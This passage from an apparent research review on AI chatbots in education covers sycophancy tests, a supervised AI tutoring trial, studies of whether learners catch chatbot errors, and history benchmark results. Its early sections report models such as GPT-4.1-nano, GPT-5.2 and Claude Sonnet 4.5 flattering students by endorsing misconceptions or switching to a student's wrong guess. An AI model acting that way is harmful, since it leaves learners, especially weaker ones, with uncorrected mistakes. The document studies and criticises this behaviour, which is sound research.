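Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, isolated the effect of the student's own answer by keeping each question fixed and changing only what the student said about it. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects, including high-school, college and professional material. They answered each question with a single letter under five conditions. One was a neutral request for the right answer. In the other four, the student either asked "Is it …?"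 about a right or a wrong option, or said they were deciding between two options, of which one or neither was right.

With neutral wording, accuracy ranged from 68% for GPT-4.1-nano to 84% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The effects of suggesting an answer were largest in GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, where mentioning a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points and mentioning the right one raised it by up to 14.7. The gap between the most and least helpful wording was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano but only about 8 for GPT-4o. Arvin notes that OpenAI sometimes used smaller models for people without a ChatGPT subscription, so these students may have had a model whose answers depended more on how they worded the question. Wording also affected GPT-4.1 more than GPT-4o, which came out nearly a year earlier.

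Both models switched more often to an option the student had mentioned than to some other option. The rates were 18.8% and 2.8% of cases for GPT-4.1-nano, and 4.4% and 2.6% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4.1-nano sometimes gave far too much weight to a student's guess, even allowing that a guess is some evidence of the right answer. On one question, it assigned a probability of 63.7% to the right answer and 20.7% to option C, which was wrong. When the student mentioned C, the probability it gave C rose to 98.9%. That change would be justified only if a student were more than 300 times as likely to suggest C when it is right as when it is wrong, and no ordinary student's guess is that reliable.

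#### Why this hurts students who start out wrong

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 70% of questions correctly when the wording is neutral, 85% when the student mentions the right answer and 55% when the student mentions a wrong one. Two students each ask 100 questions and always mention their own answer. The first starts out right on 80 questions and gets 80 × 0.85 + 20 × 0.55 = 79 correct replies. The second starts out right on 30 and gets 30 × 0.85 + 70 × 0.55 = 64. With neutral wording, each would get 70.

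| | Starts right on 80 of 100 | Starts right on 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct replies, neutral wording | 70 | 70 |
| Correct replies, own answer mentioned | 79 | 64 |
| Own mistakes left uncorrected, neutral wording | 6 | 21 |
| Own mistakes left uncorrected, own answer mentioned | 9 | 31.5 |

With neutral wording, the model answers both students equally well. Once they mention their answers, the stronger student gets 15 more correct replies than the weaker one. This gap understates the problem, because the stronger student's extra correct replies mostly confirm what that student already believed. The bottom two rows, which matter more for learning, show that mentioning an answer leaves the stronger student with three more uncorrected mistakes and the weaker student with about ten more.

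The example uses GPT-4.1-nano's swing. With GPT-4o's swing, the gap would be roughly a quarter as large. The example also assumes that both students' questions are equally easy for the model. Questions that students get wrong are probably harder for the model too, which would make things worse for the weaker student.

The models Arvin tested had to reply with one letter, so the effect might be smaller in a normal chat. Still, the neutral condition suggests a simple precaution. Students can ask for a solution in a new chat before revealing their own, then compare the two. This works for a self-contained problem but not for feedback on an essay or a long proof, where the model has to see the student's work.

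### GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 under pressure from a student

Sycophancy persists in more recent models. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. They used LLMs to generate 360 misconceptions, then wrote nine versions of a short dialogue about each. In each dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. They graded only the second reply, which failed if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction. Warmth and caution alone did not count as failure.

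On the 252 misconceptions reserved for the final test, GPT-5.2 failed in 14.2% of dialogues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 14.0%, but the two models failed under different kinds of pressure.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings, such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced jargon that does not fit the course | 7.7% | 17.9% |

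Failure rates were much higher for some combinations of subject and student behaviour. GPT-5.2 failed in 28.6% of economics dialogues in which the student appealed to feelings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 30.2% of chemistry dialogues in which the student used jargon. GPT-5.2 was about as likely to agree with a misconception when the student sounded unsure as when the student sounded confident.

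The 14% depends heavily on who judges the replies. The researchers used the two models as judges. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own replies as sycophantic, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 14.1% of them. The judges disagreed on 530 replies across both tutors, and the researchers reviewed all of these and classified 520 as sycophantic. They also checked a random sample of replies on which the judges had agreed, and found sycophancy in 10 of the 98 that both had passed. If that sample is representative, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, though the sample is small enough that this is only a rough estimate. The researchers who classified the replies also argue that sycophancy is a safety problem, and a stricter definition of sycophancy would lower the figure.

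These rates are not comparable with Arvin's, which measured changes in accuracy on multiple-choice questions and involved no argument, so comparing them can't show whether OpenAI's models became more or less sycophantic between 2025 and 2026. The dialogues were also artificial, and real students may push back less often or give up sooner.

Some deference can be reasonable, because a lecturer's notes may use a different convention from the textbook and a blunt correction can put a student off. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points, so they counted only replies that validated or blurred a misconception. A tutor can acknowledge the notes and the student's feelings and still state the correct answer.

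A chatbot can also err by agreeing with a student who doubts correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest, includes students who reject a complete and correct solution and ask where the mistake is. To pass, the model must say that the work is correct and name no faulty step. Failing this part alone does not prove sycophancy, because a model might call correct work wrong regardless of what the student says. In other parts of the test, the student's work contains an error, and the model must say that the work is incorrect and identify the first faulty step. A model that reports an error but can't locate it gets no credit.

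### LearnLM with a human tutor approving every message

A trial in five UK secondary schools had much better results. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM Team and the company Eedi, reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 who used Eedi's online mathematics platform in class in May and June 2025. The platform offered help when a student got the first question of a unit wrong. It had randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints and 74 to receive one-to-one tutoring by chat. It then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

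LearnLM was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that Google tuned for teaching. It drafted each message, and the human tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft before the student saw it. The screen looked the same to students either way, so their opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the results.

The tutors changed 926 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (25.6%). Some changes only deleted an emoji, and if edits of one or two characters count as approval, the approval rate rises from 74.4% to 76.4%. The most common reason for a change was pacing (44.3%). LearnLM often drafted another probing question after the student had found the answer, and the tutor let the student move on. Another 33.6% of changes improved factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

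The researchers found five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. Another said the student had chosen "certain", but the tutor's correction indicates the student had chosen "impossible".

The true rate may be higher, because the review after the trial covered the drafts that tutors had edited and would have missed any false statement a tutor approved without noticing. The definition was also much narrower than the one in Munich, which included anything confusing. The clarity edits alone come to about 311 drafts, or 8.6% of the total. Many of these drafts were correct but unhelpful, so 8.6% would overstate LearnLM's errors. It is still closer to what Herklotz and colleagues measured than 0.14% is.

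LearnLM's task was also easier than a general-purpose chatbot's. The platform had already established that the student's first answer was wrong, and the prompt explained the correct answer and the misconception that usually leads students to the option chosen. A student who pastes homework into ChatGPT normally provides none of this information.

#### What students learned

The researchers compared success rates after each kind of help, adjusting for how well students had done before the trial.

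| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a human tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

When students retried the question they had missed, those who had received either kind of tutoring did clearly better than those who had received hints. Students were randomly assigned, but those who cancelled a chat received a hint and counted in the hint group, which slightly weakens the comparison. They may have been less motivated or in more of a hurry than those who stayed.

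Supervised LearnLM's largest advantage over human tutors alone was 5.5 percentage points, on the first question of the next unit. Under the researchers' statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better on this measure. The results are good evidence that students did about as well with supervised LearnLM as with a tutor alone, and weaker evidence that they did better. The next-unit measure covered only students who continued on the same day, so the trial does not show whether the advantage lasted.

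#### What supervision contributes

No student in the trial used LearnLM without supervision, so the learning results come from the model and the tutors together. A typical session had about eight turns, so if each turn involved one draft, the tutor changed about two messages per session. The tutors caught the few factual errors that the review found, but most of their work was judging when a student had understood enough, was getting frustrated or needed a more personal reply. In interviews, tutors described students who lost interest because LearnLM's questions went on too long. Some of those extra questions might have deepened understanding, so it is uncertain how much each edit helped.

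The timing of supervision matters too. In Munich, nobody checked the feedback before students read it. In Wollongong, human tutors went over the correct answers after the session, which could fix a misunderstanding only if the student remembered what SmartTest had said and noticed the conflict. In the UK trial, a tutor could stop an error before it reached the student, but only if the tutor noticed it, and the trial did not measure how many errors tutors let through. Researchers could measure this by hiding known errors among the drafts, as they do when testing learners.

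Supervision also limits how much time the technology saves. After the trial, the researchers ran a simulation in which six tutors taught and six others played students. With LearnLM, tutors handled an average of 3.5 sessions at once instead of 2.3, but each took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9. Sessions per hour rose from about 35 to 41, and the estimated cost per session fell from £1.00 to £0.86. Almost all of the £0.86 was the tutor's pay, since the model cost less than half a penny per session.

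## Whether learners notice wrong answers, and what the errors do to learning

A student who uses ChatGPT at home has no human tutor checking each message, so only the student can catch a mistake. Two experiments from July 2025 tested what happens in this situation, and their results seem to conflict. In one, learners missed most of a chatbot's errors and did much worse on practice problems. In the other, learners who always got wrong feedback still learned more than those who got none.

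### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling an online course platform. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search whenever they wanted help. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it to do so.

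According to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a press release from Li's university, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. The release also states that learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a control group whose chatbot made none.

Some learners may have spotted an error without pressing the button, so the true rate of noticing could be above 15%. The practice scores put a rough ceiling on it. Suppose that learners who noticed an error did as well as the control group, at about 63%, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. To produce an average of about 27.5%, the share who noticed would have to be

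27.5 / 63 ≈ 0.44

Some misled learners probably got the problem right anyway, which would make the share smaller. On these assumptions, more than half of the learners did not notice the error.

The study was quasi-experimental, meaning the researchers did not assign people to groups fully at random and had to use statistical methods to isolate the effect of the errors. Still, ordinary differences between groups would not easily explain a gap of about 35 percentage points. How long the damage lasted is less certain. A learner who applies a false rule to the next problem will get it wrong, but may not remember the rule a week later.

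Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, or belief in their own ability. This may be because learners who got problems wrong blamed themselves instead of the chatbot.

#### Why learners did not check

Many participants checked a reply only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. This works for someone revising a familiar topic, but a beginner knows little that a reply could conflict with, and a beginner with a misconception may check the correct replies and accept the false ones. Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li told Stevens News that chatbots' eloquence and confidence make them seem competent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

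*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a later study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found the same connection with trust. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while those who knew more about how chatbots work were more likely to. A warmer tone made no clear difference.

In Li's study, people with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores more for women and for learners who knew less statistics. These subgroups are small in a study of 177 people, so the gender result in particular needs repeating. The result for prior knowledge is easier to believe because it fits how participants decided what to check.

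It also matches research on programming. The 2026 review *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* cites a 2024 study by Prather and colleagues in which stronger novices could ignore an AI tool's poor suggestions, while struggling students could follow them and go further wrong. A chatbot can therefore widen the gap between strong and weak students even if it makes the same mistakes for everyone, and sycophancy widens the gap further.

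### Feedback that was wrong every time

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 252 learners on an online mathematics platform. Each learner worked on twelve problems covering three learning objectives. One group received only accurate LLM-written feedback, a second received feedback with errors half the time, a third received feedback with an error every time, and a fourth received no feedback. The LLM hallucinated the errors, whereas Li's team wrote theirs themselves.

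Learners whose feedback was always accurate or always wrong improved significantly between the tests before and after the lesson. Both groups also gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly.

#### Did noticing the errors help people learn?

Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. Several results support this. The group spent significantly more time on the task and reported significantly more confusion than learners who got no feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong.

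Earlier research makes it plausible that chatbot errors could help students learn. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites studies in which working on and correcting wrong solutions led to deeper understanding than studying only correct ones. In such exercises, though, the student's task is to correct the solution, whereas a student reading chatbot feedback expects it to be right.

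Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but the effect of feedback on learning did not depend significantly on prior knowledge. If noticing errors helps learning, these learners should have benefited most. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because learners who start with high scores have less room to improve.

The half-wrong group's results are harder to explain, because these learners also saw plenty of errors and should have had some of the same benefit. Perhaps learners whose feedback is always wrong soon stop trusting it and work the problem out alone, while those whose feedback is right half the time have to judge each piece and sometimes get it wrong.

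Chance could also produce this pattern. The 252 learners were split into four groups of about 63. If the average gain were 2.2 times its standard error in the always-wrong group and 1.5 times in the half-wrong group, only the larger gain would pass the usual threshold of about 2. But the difference between the two gains would be only about half its own standard error ((2.2 − 1.5) / √2 ≈ 0.5), which is no evidence that the groups differed.

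Learners may also have benefited from the correct parts of wrong feedback. A worked solution with one arithmetic slip still shows which method to use and the order of its steps. Steinbach and colleagues recommend that future studies separate different kinds of error. It would also help to add a group that gets no feedback but spends as long on the problems as the always-wrong group did, since extra time alone might produce the gain.

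The tests before and after each lesson used the same questions, so learners could improve by remembering them. Every group had this advantage, so it can't by itself explain why the always-wrong group beat the group without feedback. It does mean the gains may not carry over to new problems.

Steinbach and colleagues contradict themselves about whether learners found the feedback useful. In their abstract, they report that the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but also that perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. They use the second statement to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to learning. Since the two statements can't both be right, the trial doesn't support that argument.

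### Which result applies to ordinary chatbot use

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared wrong answers with right ones, while the surprising result from Steinbach and colleagues compares wrong feedback with no feedback. Feedback with errors could be better than no feedback and still much worse than accurate feedback.

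Whether learners notice an error probably also depends on what kind it is. A learner can often catch a slip in a mathematics solution by redoing the step or noticing that the answer looks wrong, but a beginner can't check a false statement about a statistical concept by recalculating. GPT-4 made both kinds of error in its feedback on the Munich statistics exam.

Steinbach's experiment differs from normal use most in how often the answers were wrong. No popular chatbot is wrong every time, so students don't see the constant errors that may have put Steinbach's learners on guard. The Hechinger Report describes a May 2024 study by Pardos and Bhandari, two members of the same team, in which ChatGPT's methods and answers to algebra and statistics problems were wrong a third of the time. That rate is closer to the one seen by the half-wrong group, which did not improve significantly. Current models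 make far fewer errors than that on textbook questions, and a student who has just read thirty good answers has little reason to suspect the next one.

Steinbach's trial has the stronger design, because the researchers assigned learners at random and registered their plan in advance. But Li's study applies better to a student learning a new topic from a chatbot that is usually right. The trial is more relevant to teachers who want to use wrong answers deliberately, since it suggests that an error can be harmless or even useful when learners notice it.

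### Can students spot an error when someone asks them to?

Learners in Li's study had to learn statistics while watching for mistakes. Deutsch and Oca asked engineering students only to check answers for mistakes. In their survey at Duke University, 38 students who had taken or were taking the relevant courses looked at four physics questions, each with an answer and a short explanation from GPT-5.1. Two answers were right and two were wrong. Without using AI tools, the students marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence.

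A learner checking a chatbot's answer can mistake a wrong answer for a right one (false acceptance) or a right answer for a wrong one (false rejection).

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly | Students who misjudged it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 36 | 2 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity, wrong | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity, right | 26 | 12 |

Students accepted wrong solutions in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). GPT-5.1 gave each wrong solution in most trials, so asking it again would probably not have exposed the errors, but students recognised them in more than 90% of judgements.

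Deutsch and Oca found that engineering students were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, so the students were, if anything, too suspicious. Deutsch and Oca nevertheless conclude that students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions, and at one point they report the comparison in reverse.

When most answers are right, students who are too suspicious reject many correct ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and students judge them as they did in the Duke survey. They would accept about 8 of the wrong answers and reject about 190 of the 900 right ones, so about two-thirds of the answers they rejected would be correct. Rejecting a correct answer wastes time if students then check a textbook, and does more harm if they replace it with their own mistaken explanation.

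Students probably accept wrong answers more often in everyday use than they did in the survey, where they were told to judge each solution and half the solutions shown were wrong. A student at home gets no such instruction. The survey questions also came from well-known tests on material the students had already studied, so some students may have seen them before.

#### Do heavy AI users judge answers worse?

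More frequent AI users made fewer correct judgements. The correlation was −0.364 (p = .025) on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy at detecting hallucinations, but they calculated the correlation from all four judgements together. In 16 of the 22 mistakes, students rejected a right answer, so the correlation may mostly reflect heavier users being too suspicious and is poor evidence that they are more gullible.

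The sample is also small, and the average student judged 3.4 of the four solutions correctly, so a few mistakes could change the result. Even if the correlation is real, it doesn't show that using AI makes students worse at judging its answers, because students who find physics difficult may use AI more. Li and colleagues found that less experienced chatbot users reported fewer errors, which is a difference in the other direction.

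Students were highly confident in most of their judgements, whether they were right or wrong. Those who rated themselves as better at detecting hallucinations did slightly worse, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = .066).

#### A harder test at King's College London

Economics students did far worse when they had to say what was wrong. Dang and Nguyen (2025), in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, studied 211 second-year students whose graded coursework included a response containing a factual error. Only 20% identified the error. *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (2025), by the same researchers, reports that the response came from ChatGPT-3.5 and that the course was compulsory econometrics. The question was worth 15% of the assignment's mark, according to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*,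 and students were told to judge the econometrics and ignore the style.

These students knew they were evaluating an AI's work, had marks at stake and could consult their course materials, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the result. Students with strong grades, good interpretive and writing skills and a sceptical attitude to AI did better, while the ability to apply memorised knowledge helped less.

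Deutsch and Oca also cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2024) of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, in which participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases. Clear, professional-sounding explanations seemed to hide the mistakes. The four studies give very different rates.

| Study | What people had to do | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Report problems while learning statistics | About 15% |
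| Dang and Nguyen | Identify the error in an econometrics answer | 20% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Judge answers to programming questions | Just over 60% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Mark physics solutions as correct or incorrect | 92% |

Part of the gap comes from the tasks. A student who marks everything as incorrect will catch every error in the Duke survey, but nobody can explain an error by guessing. Subtracting the rate at which students rejected right answers from the rate at which they rejected wrong ones is a simple adjustment, and it lowers the Duke figure from 92% to 71%, still far above 20%. The King's students were probably also less familiar with the material, since they did the exercise in the fifth week of their course.

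### How AI advice affects people's willingness to say "I don't know"

A learner who realises that they don't know something can look it up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to a chatbot's answer makes people less likely to admit ignorance. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer.

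Some participants could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model the researchers used because it was easy to build into their survey. The researchers had chosen questions that the model almost always got wrong. In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those with access declined 3%.

In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants for accuracy. A right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The third study, with 843 people, showed the payment rule beside every question. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the shares of right and declined answers.

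| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people without AI would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions (6 × 10 × (0.27 − 0.32) = −3), and people with AI would lose about 36 cents (6 × 10 × (0.16 − 0.76) = −36). Payment made them ask for advice less often and get more answers right, but most still answered questions they would have done better to leave blank.

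Across the experiments, without payment for accuracy, participants got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI available, so some must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Yet in the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. In another experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, only 1% of answers were refusals.

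Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants couldn't have known that in advance. Chatbots answer many factual questions correctly, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got all but the hardest of these film questions right. Following the advice could therefore be a reasonable habit that failed here. The researchers acknowledge they did not test whether people behave the same way when the AI is usually right.

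The experiments also did not involve coursework. Film trivia questions don't require working anything out, participants had no reason to remember the answers, and students rarely get credit for leaving homework questions blank. The results are most relevant to the moment before a student looks something up. If having an answer available removes the feeling of not knowing, the student may never open the textbook, which would help explain why Li's participants used theirs so little to catch errors.

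### Design changes that might help learners notice errors

#### Shorter answers and stated uncertainty

In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared versions of a science and mathematics chatbot that gave shorter answers or always expressed uncertainty. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it. Shorter answers did not lead learners to consult other resources more, and the finding does not extend to factual errors, which a short answer can state just as smoothly.

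The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made learners less likely to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that expressions of uncertainty must be more credible, and that learners who stop using the chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

Attaching a warning to every answer can backfire. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and learners normally accept 90% of answers, right or wrong. If the warnings lower acceptance to 70%, learners accept two fewer wrong answers (7 instead of 9) but 18 fewer right ones (63 instead of 81). A warning that appeared mainly on wrong answers would work much better, but the chatbot would have to recognise its likely errors, and the errors it makes consistently show little sign of being wrong.

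#### Warnings that the chatbot can make mistakes

Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested a similar warning with 252 seventh-grade students in Tokyo in autumn 2025. The students practised solving systems of linear equations in a program where a cartoon fox gave hints. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. The researchers had written all the hints in advance, so the fox never made an error.

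Students who read the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for those who didn't read it. They did not make significantly fewer errors or spend significantly more time on each step. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made students more reflective. But the extra hints came from the same source the warning was about, so asking for them is a poor substitute for checking elsewhere. The fox made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps students catch them.

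#### Practice and timing

A learner may take a warning seriously and still not know what to look for. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends giving students repeated practice with AI answers that are correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or correct for the wrong reason. Students also need an independent way to check the answers, such as running a test on code. Practice with only wrong answers might teach students to reject everything, which the Duke results suggest is already a risk.

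Dang and Nguyen report that structured feedback after the coursework reduced the initial differences in students' ability to detect errors. Their evidence on students' attitudes is much weaker. Two months later, they told some students that only 20% of the class had found the error, then asked how confident and worried they felt, but only 43 students responded. They write that this information made students less confident and more worried, but the averages in their table show the opposite, possibly because they swapped the column labels.

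Teachers can also change when students use a chatbot. Li suggests withholding it when students first meet a concept and allowing it once they know the basics and are preparing for a test. No experiment described here compared early and late use, but the suggestion follows from how her participants checked answers, since students who have already learned the material are more likely to notice when an answer conflicts with it.

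### How far to trust claims of large learning gains

A widely cited meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) of ChatGPT's effect on learning has been retracted, as 404 Media's *'Nature' Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* recounts. In the paper, published in May 2025, Wang and Fan reported a large positive effect on learning performance, based on 51 studies. That result seemed to support the argument that missed errors matter little if students who use chatbots learn much more overall. The paper appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, not in *Nature* as the headline suggests.

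Wang and Fan claimed an effect of 0.867 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student using ChatGPT would outscore about 81% of the students without it. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous errors in how they extracted data from the original studies, as well as inconsistent reporting. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026. The editor writes in the *Retraction Note* (2026) that the problems undermined confidence in both the analysis and its conclusions, and that the authors had not responded to correspondence about the retraction.

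The problem goes beyond one paper. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 had positive findings, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. Chatbots may still help students learn, and the UK trial of supervised LearnLM found clear benefits over pre-written hints. But even a sound estimate of the average benefit could hide the harm that Li and colleagues measured, because gains on the many topics a chatbot explains correctly can outweigh losses on the few it gets wrong.

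## History and culture: how gaps in training data show in answers

Bias in how a chatbot covers a subject affects every student who asks about that subject. The chatbot can lack a fact, such as whether an early society on the Ghanaian coast had professional soldiers. It can give a one-sided account, such as describing a territorial dispute the way one of the two countries would. It can also favor a particular style, for example by turning a paragraph about Diwali into a description of a family holiday that could take place anywhere.

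### The Seshat test of historical knowledge

*Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, August 2024) tested seven models on questions from the Seshat Global History Databank. Historians, archaeologists and research assistants have been building it since 2011. The databank records whether past societies had features such as writing, courts or battle axes, mostly between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. The test used about 36,000 entries on more than 600 societies in 35 areas of the world.

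For each feature, the model had to choose between "present", "absent", "inferred present" and "inferred absent". The inferred answers apply when direct evidence is sparse or lacking but indirect evidence points one way. In one worked example in the prompt, the question is whether people in the Basin of Mexico used dogs in war between 6000 and 2001 BCE. The answer is "absent", because a historian lists war dogs among the novelties the Spanish introduced in the sixteenth century.

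GPT-4-Turbo got 53% of the questions right, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a database page about the test, but plain accuracy is misleading because a program that always answered "present" would get about 47%. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each of the four answers. Always answering "present" then scores 25%, the same as random guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 46.0%, or 28% after correcting for guessing.

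The models had difficulty judging whether something was present or absent, as well as how direct the evidence was. When the researchers counted only "present" and "absent", the best model, GPT-4o, scored 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The prompts printed in the paper also contain a contradiction. The general instructions use B for "absent" and D for "inferred absent", while the questions use B for "inferred present" and D for "absent". If the models received the prompts as printed, they may have lost some marks by following the wrong list.

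### Differences between regions and periods

The table gives the balanced accuracy of three of the models by region.

| Region | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Central and South Asia | 46.7% | 45.3% | 41.5% |
| North America | 46.3% | 45.2% | 43.4% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 46.1% | 43.8% | 40.4% |
| East and South-East Asia | 44.7% | 44.1% | 39.0% |
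| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

The models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, but all three did better on Latin America than on Europe, so they didn't simply favour the West. The gap between Europe and sub-Saharan Africa is small enough to be due to chance for GPT-4-Turbo, but not for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the societies predate colonisation, and "North America" means the areas around Cahokia and the Finger Lakes, so its score is little evidence of how well the models know United States history.

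Differences within a region could be larger than those between regions. GPT-4-Turbo scored 44.4% on the Niger Inland Delta but 25.2% on the Ghanaian Coast, which is no better than guessing. A student writing about the Ghanaian Coast would learn little about the model's accuracy on that topic from its average score for sub-Saharan Africa.

Accuracy was higher for earlier periods. GPT-4-Turbo scored 55.3% on 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7% on 1500 to 2000 CE, although historians know far more about recent centuries. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the complexity of more recent data lowered the models' accuracy. General knowledge may also answer more of the questions about early periods. For example, knowing roughly when writing began is enough to work out that a society in 7500 BCE had no written fiction.

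### Thin training text or thin evidence?

Models may do badly on some regions because historians also know less about them. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that historical knowledge is uneven and that Seshat relies mostly on sources in English. The answer key may therefore be weaker for regions whose historians publish in other languages, and a model could be marked wrong for an answer it learned from a better source.

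A Seshat question can have a correct answer even when evidence is thin, because that answer can be "inferred absent". But historians usually write less about places with little evidence, which also leaves less text to train models on. The regional averages therefore can't separate the effect of thin evidence from the effect of having less training text.

On questions about the Ghanaian Coast, GPT-4o scored 39.2%, 14 points more than GPT-4-Turbo, which did no better than chance. The questions and the state of historical knowledge were the same for both models, so thin evidence alone can't explain GPT-4-Turbo's low score.

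A more direct test would give each model the passages on which Seshat's researchers based their answers. If the regional gap disappeared, that would mean the evidence was adequate and the models had lacked the knowledge. Specialists in each region could also answer the questions independently. Where the specialists disagreed, the problem would more likely be the evidence than the models' lack of knowledge.

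Another approach is to ask about facts that are well documented everywhere. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes WorldBench, a test based on public economic data, in which error rates were much higher for poorer countries. The figures exist for those countries too, so missing evidence is a poor explanation for the gap. The same paper cites an audit of text, speech and video datasets in which South American material made up less than 0.2% on average. Yet GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate on Latin America in the Seshat test, so a region's overall share of the data doesn't predict accuracy on every subject.

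### Newer models on history and culture

The Seshat scores are probably a poor guide to current chatbots. The Stanford page lists results for only seven models, and *Reasoning4Sciences*, a June 2026 review, found that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. More recent evidence comes from tests with different questions.

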